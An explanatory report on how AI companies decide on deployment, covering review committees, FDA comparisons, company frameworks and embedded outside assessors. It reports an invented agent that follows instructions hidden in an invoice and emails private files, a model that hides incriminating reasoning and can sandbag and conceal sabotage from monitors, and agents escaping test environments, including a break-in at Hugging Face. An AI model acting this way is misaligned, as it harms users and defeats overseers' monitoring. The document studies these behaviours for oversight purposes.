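Research on internal audit is more useful for recording the verdict. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, proposes an internal audit in stages, from defining its scope to reflecting on the results. Each stage produces documents that together make up the audit report. If the committee keeps similar documents, internal auditors can later pick a few verdicts and check whether the evidence supported them and whether the owners met the conditions attached to them.

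### An invented case

A company has built an office agent that reads a customer's email, edits files and pays invoices. It wants to release the agent to 2,000 business customers on 22 March. The committee's seven members receive the evaluation report on 22 February and meet on 1 March.

The agent scored well, completing 188 of 200 office tasks and making no wrong payments in 300 varied jobs. It solved four of 12 hacking exercises, and the report concludes that its hacking ability is limited. The product head, who sits on the committee, answers questions and then leaves, so six members vote.

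| The committee's question | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the version you want to release? | No. The building team has since trained it for five more weeks and added a web browser | The payment results may no longer hold |
| How did it do with half the token budget? | It solved two hacking exercises with 1 million tokens and four with 2 million | The evaluator stopped while the score was still rising |
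| How many tokens can a customer use? | Up to 20 million per job | A customer's agent could do more than the tested one |
| Who changed the report? | The product head, who manages the evaluator, removed a paragraph | The committee asks for the first draft |

The evaluator gives the last answer in the private session. The missing paragraph describes four jobs in which the agent followed instructions hidden in an invoice and emailed private files to a stranger. No money moved, so these jobs still counted as successes in the payment test.

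The payment result is also weaker than it looks. Even for the old version, 300 jobs without a wrong payment can't rule out an error rate of 1%. If each of the 2,000 customers gave the agent 50 jobs a day, that rate would mean 1,000 wrong payments a day.

The committee votes five to one to return the evaluation for named tests. It also relies on the existing report for a narrower use, a trial in which 30 employees can use the tested version without the browser. The trial caps each job at 2 million tokens, blocks outgoing email and requires a person to approve every payment. The dissenting member would have rejected the report because a manager removed one finding and might have influenced others that nobody can see. The majority replies in the record that the trial's limits would contain the harm even if another fault is hidden in the report.

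| Condition | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the release version and list every change since the tested one | Head of engineering | 3 March |
| Have the evaluator report to the chief risk officer instead of the product head | Chief executive | 3 March |
| Run 3,000 payment jobs and 300 hidden-instruction attacks on the release version | Evaluator | 19 March |
| Repeat the hacking exercises with up to 20 million tokens | Evaluator | 19 March |
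| End the employee trial unless the committee renews it | Head of finance | 31 March |

The committee meets again on 26 March. The release version has made no wrong payments in 3,000 jobs. It solved five hacking exercises with 10 million tokens and the same number with 20 million, so the original conclusion about hacking was roughly right, although the first report couldn't support it. But the agent sent private files to a stranger in 27 of the 300 attacks.

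All six members vote to rely on the new evaluation, and the chief executive uses it to refuse the release. The building team then adds a safeguard that requires a person to confirm any message or payment to a new recipient. This change reopens the matter, so the evaluator repeats the attacks, also tries to get around the safeguard, and finds that no files leave without confirmation. The committee approves the updated evaluation on 9 April, and the chief executive releases the agent on 12 April, three weeks late.

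### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings of the FDA's outside advisers on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes the researchers could compare, or 88%. Nobody has published comparable figures for AI committees.

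The FDA departed from its advisory committees' advice much more often when that advice was negative. By November 2022 it had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees had supported (97%) and 20 of the 60 that they had opposed (33%). Not all of these 20 approvals overruled the advisers. The median wait for approved drugs was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, so new evidence may have arrived in between. One year after the vote, the FDA had followed positive and negative advice about equally often (85% and 88% of the time).

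Earlier research found disagreement in the other direction. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) classified 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that when the FDA disagreed with its advisers, it tended to be less willing than they were to approve a product. The study followed each drug for only a year, which probably explains part of the difference.

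Only eight of 325 FDA advisory committee meetings with a regulatory vote returned to a question that a committee had already voted on. In six of those eight, the committee had first opposed the drug and then supported it. The FDA chose which drugs to bring back, so these cases aren't typical, but they show that advisers do change their minds. For two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, advisers voted to delay approval until trial results were available, and the FDA approved both without waiting. Daval and colleagues' counts of meetings and votes can't show why the FDA held so few second meetings, though *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets the lack of them as an attempt to avoid outside scrutiny.

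An AI company can avoid the doubt by requiring the evaluator to send new results to the committee whenever the committee has returned or rejected an evaluation. The company can also decide in advance which deployments need a review. By contrast, the FDA generally chooses when to consult its advisers, and it held 50 meetings with them in 2012 but only 18 in 2021.

An organisation that overrules a committee can also lose its advisers. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* reports that 10 of 11 committee members voted against Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's treatment. The FDA approved it in June 2021, and several members resigned.

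### Objections to committees

Critics often call committees rubber stamps, and NASA's history provides plenty of evidence for this. The readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight produced several inches of paper with no mention of the O-ring problem. During Columbia's last flight, the chair of the management team looked up why an earlier review had let the shuttle keep flying after a foam strike, and called the reasoning "lousy".

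A high approval rate doesn't prove that a committee is a rubber stamp, because building teams may fix problems before they submit. Even the FDA's 88% is hard to interpret. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA or predict what it already plans to do, or that the FDA may arrange meetings to get the answer it wants. An AI company can learn more by counting how many conditions changed a release. It could also occasionally give the committee a report with a deliberate fault and see whether anyone notices. If the committee misses the fault twice, the company should probably change the members or give them more time.

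Another objection is that committees blur responsibility. The building team can leave safety to the committee, the committee can say it only advised, and the approver can say the committee cleared the model. Separate votes help because the members sign for their judgement of the evaluation and the approver signs for the deployment. The building team still has to answer for the model, which is harder to enforce. In the Navy's reactor programme, the engineers who own the technical standards are responsible for safety, rather than leaving it to a separate oversight office.

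Members may also lack the expertise to judge what they read. In the cancer drug votes, a few members said they had deferred to colleagues who knew more about the disease. Deferring can be sensible, but a vote of ten to two may then reflect the knowledge of only two or three people. The FDA brings in specialists for particular meetings. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that temporary members made up half the participants at 88 meetings. An AI committee could bring in a biologist or a security researcher in the same way, and record which members had the expertise to judge each finding.

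The last common complaint is that committees slow down harmless releases. In the invented case, the company released the agent three weeks late, but it spent most of that time fixing the leak of private files. If the new tests had shown that the agent was safe, the company could have released it after the meeting on 26 March, about four days late. A company can limit delays by reserving full meetings for deployments that could do serious harm and by giving the committee a deadline. If the committee misses the deadline, the question should go to the chief executive still undecided, because treating silence as approval would encourage people to send long reports when the committee has little time to read them.

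## Who decides inside the leading AI companies?

OpenAI's chief executive can release a model against the advice of the company's review committee, or without waiting for that advice. The other leading AI companies also leave deployment decisions to senior managers, though some are vague about which ones. METR lists accountability (internal and external oversight) among the common elements of these companies' safety policies, but notes that each policy has its own approach.

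| Company and document | Who evaluates | Who reviews the evaluation | Who approves deployment | Who can overrule the approver | Does the document require outside review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Internal staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone they designate | The board | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Internal staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people | The board | In some circumstances |
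| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Internal staff | A governance body | The same body | Not named | No |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | Not named | No |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Internal staff | Executive officers or their delegates | The same officers | The board | No |
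| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Internal staff | Not named | Not named | Not named | No |

Companies revise these documents often, and the last four entries describe 2025 versions that may be out of date. A company's directors can normally overrule the approver, even where the document names nobody who can. This is a weaker check at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes.

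### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and to agents used only inside the company if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones.

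The decision has six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report. The head of preparedness leads the technical work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can ask for a "deep dive" first, such as expert attacks, laboratory studies or an outside evaluation.
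3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could happen, how well each protection works, what risk remains and what the evidence leaves out.
4. The SAG recommends deployment, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or recommends stronger safeguards or different conditions.
5. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.
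6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it or require something else.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is OpenAI's closest equivalent to a review committee, but it doesn't give a separate verdict on the evaluation. It considers how robust the tests were while deciding whether the model is dangerous, then judges the safeguards and recommends what to do. An approver could therefore receive a recommendation to deploy without learning that the members thought the tests were weak, unless someone listed this among the limitations.

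The SAG also depends heavily on the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, because the group has no power to "filibuster". This stops members from blocking a release by never finishing their review, but it would also let an impatient chief executive skip them. A deadline for the SAG's advice would prevent endless reviews without letting leadership bypass the group.

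The SAG also makes recommendations on amendments to the framework, and leadership decides, so the chief executive can approve changes to the rules that apply to their own decisions.

#### The board committee and outside experts

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, but the framework doesn't require the committee to approve each release. The committee is promised "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. The directors could still miss a decision if nobody tells them about it, as they did with the tests in India.

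Outside review is optional at each step at OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has to agree before a release. If OpenAI decides that a model needs deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". It may also ask outsiders to attack the safeguards, and the SAG may ask independent experts for their views on the evidence.

#### The documents of 2026

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, sets a lower threshold for the risks it covers, which include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Before deployment, OpenAI writes down why it considers the risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail, which would give a later reviewer something specific to check. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. However, the document refers to the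 2025 framework, which OpenAI still called the "foundation" of its approach, for the details of who approves a deployment.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the 2025 framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI no longer thought it suited the systems it was building. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A chain of approvals can't correct an underestimate if the reviewers rely on it too.

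OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. In late September it was still working on a framework for its new safety cases. In November, OpenAI wrote that decisions in the safety reviews between stages "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board committee, but it is unclear which decisions must reach either of them.

### Anthropic

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, appears to leave the decision with the same two people.

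Requiring two signatures makes it harder for one person to ignore a warning. But the officer is also an Anthropic executive, so the arrangement is less independent than it looks. The Trust is more independent of the business because its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They can choose a majority of the directors but don't vote on individual models, so they can influence a release only through the directors they choose.

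Version 3 relies on risk reports, which describe what the models can do, how they could cause harm and how well the safeguards work. The policy requires outside review of these reports only in some circumstances, although METR has reviewed several. A risk report can cover more than the tests of a single model, but outsiders might not review it before a release, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, but version 3 drops that promise for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses alone, a careless one may take the lead. But nobody can now enforce a pause by pointing to a missing safeguard. Somebody has to judge how far ahead Anthropic is, and the executives best informed about that also have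 the most to lose from a pause.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind asks for a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. In 2025 it extended this to some large internal deployments. A governance body has to find the safety case adequate. That decision is close to a judgment of the evidence, and a body may be better than one executive at resisting pressure to meet a launch date. But the company's framework doesn't specify which body makes a given decision, so outsiders can't tell whether its members also run the product.

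Meta and Microsoft both give the decision to senior managers. Microsoft adds internal audit and board oversight, so its arrangement fits the three lines model better than the others do. xAI makes someone responsible for reducing each risk, but that person can't necessarily stop a release.

A company that names its approver isn't necessarily safer than one that doesn't. OpenAI's framework is the easiest of the six to criticise, partly because it's the most specific about who can do what.

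### The limited release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how the 2025 framework worked in practice. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, while the rest continued.

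The framework has a stricter rule for models at the Critical level, which requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls such a model needs. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August, OpenAI had not confirmed that a model was at the Critical level but could not rule it out, and its governance framework describes treating models as over a threshold in that situation. Whether OpenAI followed the rule therefore depends on whether the controls it announced that day count as the ones it had to specify, and OpenAI was the only judge of that.

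The pause affected staff. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that people would be unable to proceed with their workloads until the new requirements were met.

OpenAI then tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports a perfect score. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in browser software that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI rated Astra Critical,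 the first model it had placed at that level.

The evidence on safeguards was also better than for the predecessor:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests designed to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems when given the hardest ExploitGym tasks | 56% | 0% |

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the framework's condition for release. It released Astra on 3 September but at first limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. This resembles one of the four verdicts described earlier, relying on an evaluation for a narrower use. The refusal figure alone couldn't have justified wider use, since an attacker can try again after a refusal.

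Not all the findings favoured release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. When OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI gave weight to having instructed the model to do this, and to other tests in which Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. That is reasonable, but those other tests are harder to trust when a model is better at hiding its reasoning.

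The table of contents of OpenAI's card lists sections on evaluations by two outside groups, AISI and Apollo. A third, SecureBio, made its shortened assessment. This outside involvement was more than the framework required.

On 9 September, after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart comparing models, to reduce confusion. Readers can't tell whether the SAG had seen the same warning six days earlier.

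### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests found the alignment problems described earlier. Those problems don't necessarily amount to severe harm as the Preparedness Framework defines it. But OpenAI had said that a model with Astra's hacking ability needs "a very high standard for alignment", because it could cause damage without a malicious user. If GPT-6.1 Astra was about as capable, worse behaviour would have weakened a central part of the case for releasing it. That link is an inference, since OpenAI hasn't published its full reasoning.

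The decision is good evidence that an internal evaluation can stop a launch at a company with a strong commercial interest in going ahead, but weaker evidence that one usually would. September 2026 was an unusual month. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes a series of disclosures about agents escaping their test environments, including OpenAI agents that got into government websites. Releasing a model that had become worse at staying within its limits would have embarrassed a company under that much scrutiny. Stopping the launch also brought political attention, as President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson called the heads of the AI companies to a meeting at the White House after the cancellation.

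The stop was also short. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a new version of Astra, appeared on 17 November, about seven weeks after the shelving. OpenAI gave up only one version of the product, which makes the decision easier to copy, because a company that can replace a faulty version within weeks has less reason to argue that the faults are acceptable.

#### What outsiders can't see

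OpenAI has published far more about the release of GPT-6 Astra than about the shelving of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders don't know how large the successor's drop in alignment was, whether OpenAI had set a limit beforehand, what the SAG recommended, or whether the chief executive needed persuading. The decision would be evidence of cautious executives if leadership overruled an SAG recommendation to release, but of an effective committee if leadership accepted the SAG's objection.

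The two cases also don't show how often companies release a model despite a bad evaluation result. Suppose a company's evaluators raise serious concerns about ten models, and the company shelves one and releases nine. If it publicizes only the decision to shelve one, the public will wrongly conclude that it usually acts on its evaluators' concerns.

The framework wouldn't settle this even if OpenAI followed it fully. OpenAI records the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying, but not the SAG's recommendation or any dissent. Publishing one line on whether leadership followed the recommendation would reveal no dangerous detail, and over several years it would show how much influence the SAG has.

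### The chief executive as approver

The best argument for leaving the decision with the chief executive is that everybody then knows whom to blame, which is harder to tell with a committee. A chief executive can also order measures that a safety group can only recommend, such as more staff for testing or a month's delay to a product, and can act at once when new evidence arrives. Under OpenAI's framework, leadership is responsible for funding the safeguards and has the power to approve deployment, so the person who accepts the remaining risk can't say that someone else refused the money to reduce it.

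The chief executive may have selfish reasons for caution too. Fladgate reports that Zuckerberg thinks AI companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. A disaster would damage the company's reputation, and its customers might leave.

But those incentives reflect only the harm the company itself would suffer. As in the earlier example, a company that counts only its own losses may release a model despite an alarm. The chief executive is also responsible for revenue and keeping up with competitors, and hears about both every day, while a rare catastrophe may never happen during their time in the job.

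The accountability argument also depends on the public knowing who decided. OpenAI announced Astra's rating only as what "we believe", and the framework allows the chief executive to delegate the decision. This makes it much less clear who is to blame than it would be with a signed decision.

The board is supposed to correct bad decisions, but directors may find it hard to use their strongest power, which is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. A director who remembers this may hesitate to challenge a chief executive over one model. Delaying a release is a much smaller step, so the board committee's power to delay is probably more useful, if the committee sees the Safety Advisory Group's advice before the launch.

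Governments have no veto in this arrangement either. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that representatives of both companies told a British parliamentary committee how they would respond if AISI or an intelligence agency warned them about a model. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said his company would check the warning immediately and could halt training or deployment. Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith said his company would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence. In both cases the company would decide whether the warning was strong enough to act on.

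Both men added that they can't always switch a model off, because other firms may be running it on their own computers. The chief executive has the most control before release, so the board and any outside evaluator would need to be heard then.

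## How independent are the assessors now working inside AI companies?

Outside assessors have begun to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they may find a problem while the company can still hold a model back. They largely control their own conclusions, but OpenAI decides much of what its assessors can see and which employees they can talk to. Anthropic has promised its assessor more freedom. Neither company appears to have agreed to delay a release until its assessors report.

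### The promise of employee-like access

Earlier arrangements left the companies with more control. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public details METR could publish.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI's premises to test the system that monitors the company's agents. They worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

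The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was also brief. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who carried it out had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and one of the researchers later said the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access". This would let them search the code, follow arguments between colleagues and ask why a test disappeared from the plan, rather than review only the documents someone chose to give them.

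OpenAI published principles for this work ten days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases at every stage from training to public release, and to check whether teams had followed the conditions in them. Companies would get time to fix problems before assessors published, and could request redactions. Allowing time for fixes makes sense when a finding would help an attacker, but is harder to justify when the finding is that a team ignored its own rules, because publishing that would help attackers very little.

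### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement first, on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built.

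OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. The newsletter thezvi quotes much of the announcement, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest account of any single agreement.

| Assessor | Task | What the company provides | What the assessor can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Internal tools and systems | Its assessments, after limited redactions |
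| Apollo at OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, after redactions |
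| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | One report, after redactions, on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study what happens inside models during training, to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons from the work as it proceeds |

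Apollo has a team of six for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigators. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't settled what it will cover.

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers their computing costs and lends them devices and a workspace. It is less clear who pays for the other three.

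Goodfire's work looks the least like an independent check. ITPro reports that the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, that is closer to supplementation than to confirmation. Goodfire also has financial links to the industry, including an investment from Anthropic. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an approach Goodfire is said to have turned down. A committee could still learn a lot from Goodfire's findings, but it should treat them as expert help for the team building the models.

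#### Breadth and depth

Six people may be too few to assess a whole company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and expects METR's six to spend most of their time at Anthropic keeping up with the documents. OpenAI's narrower tasks partly avoid this problem because a small team can examine one training run thoroughly, but who picks the run then matters a great deal. In METR's case, the agreement specifies the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it.

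OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although its September principles had called for something very close to that. METR's task at Anthropic does include safety practices.

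### How the terms compare with the Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum set five conditions in its letter of 18 September, and OpenAI's agreements come closest to meeting the one on using several organisations. OpenAI chose four organisations with different skills. The Forum also wants assessors to be able to express their disagreements, which is less likely when each is answering a separate question. If Apollo and METR both examined the same training run and reached different conclusions, the committee would learn which findings were less reliable.

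The terms on independence and editorial control are mixed. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company needs some such check, but it could also use it to keep out a harsh critic. The assessors also have their own rules. Apollo Research, for example, recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating.

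Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That is much broader than the letter's exception for sensitive material, because almost everything an assessor sees inside a company is non-public. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, which is a useful limit. If Apollo found that training had rewarded a model for hiding its actions, OpenAI could have the details of the reward removed but not the finding, so readers would have to take the finding on trust.

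Both assessors can say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood couldn't do independently after the summer pilot. Transluce will also report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, but it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that broke into Hugging Face was one of those, so the public might not learn of a similar finding by Transluce.

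The letter also calls for prompt, unfiltered contact with the board. Transluce must first take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate them to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. This gives Transluce a real route to the board, but a dispute that took three weeks to reach the board would use up half of the pilot.

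Another of the letter's conditions concerns retaliation, and Transluce's published terms include no promise against it. OpenAI could punish a harsh report without suing anyone, because it decides whether Transluce gets more access during the pilot, and the two have yet to finalise the details of a longer assessment planned for early 2027.

#### Access to systems and people

OpenAI's terms are furthest from the letter on access, and from Altman's promise too. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, she asks readers to imagine being an employee who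 has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Mother Jones makes similar criticisms and objects that each assessor has different terms. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and says embedded assessments can't replace other kinds of public transparency and oversight.

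Starting small is defensible, since one leak to a rival could end the experiment. The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic had no standard either and announced much broader access a month earlier.

### What employees can tell an assessor

Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

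The rule protects against honest mistakes, such as an employee repeating a rumour or misremembering a date. How serious its drawbacks are depends on what the employee reveals. If an engineer tells Apollo that monitoring was off for two days during a training run, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. But if the engineer describes a meeting in which a manager chose to ignore a warning, Apollo may be unable to see any record of it and would need the company to confirm an embarrassing fact about itself.

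If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, so employees who fear their manager's reaction probably won't get in touch.

#### The dismissed researchers

That fear may have grown since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. Its sources, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

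The researchers' accounts differ from one another. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

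Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property, and the researchers wrote in their joint letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

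OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It declined to go into detail because it generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that their misconduct wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

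Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers have given only their own accounts. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be an inconvenient critic.

The effect on assessments doesn't depend much on the answer. An OpenAI employee now knows that two colleagues lost their jobs after working with outside safety groups, but doesn't know exactly what they did wrong, so the cautious response is to say less. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with such groups, to keep its promise on embedded assessors, and to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its November protocols cover conversations between employees and assessors, but Korbak called the September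 promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

### Testing safety claims

Apollo proposes that assessors verify or refute specific claims a company makes about safety. OpenAI's September principles also define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its conditions, assumptions and limits stated. At OpenAI, Apollo will assess four:

- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion (working covertly against its developers).
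- Strong evaluations and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while employees were using them.
- If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

The first claim can't be tested on the finished model alone. Apollo Research argues that assessors looking for scheming should study the whole training run, including earlier checkpoints, the rewards the model received and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo plans to offer such assessments, so it would benefit if companies agreed, but its argument fits what happened before the Hugging Face incident, when nobody read the evidence from training.

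The claims also depend on one another. A single transcript of a model sabotaging its monitor would refute the third claim, but finding no such transcript supports it only if the fourth is true, because a model that can hide its reasoning could sabotage its monitor without the transcripts showing it. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra have already raised that concern.

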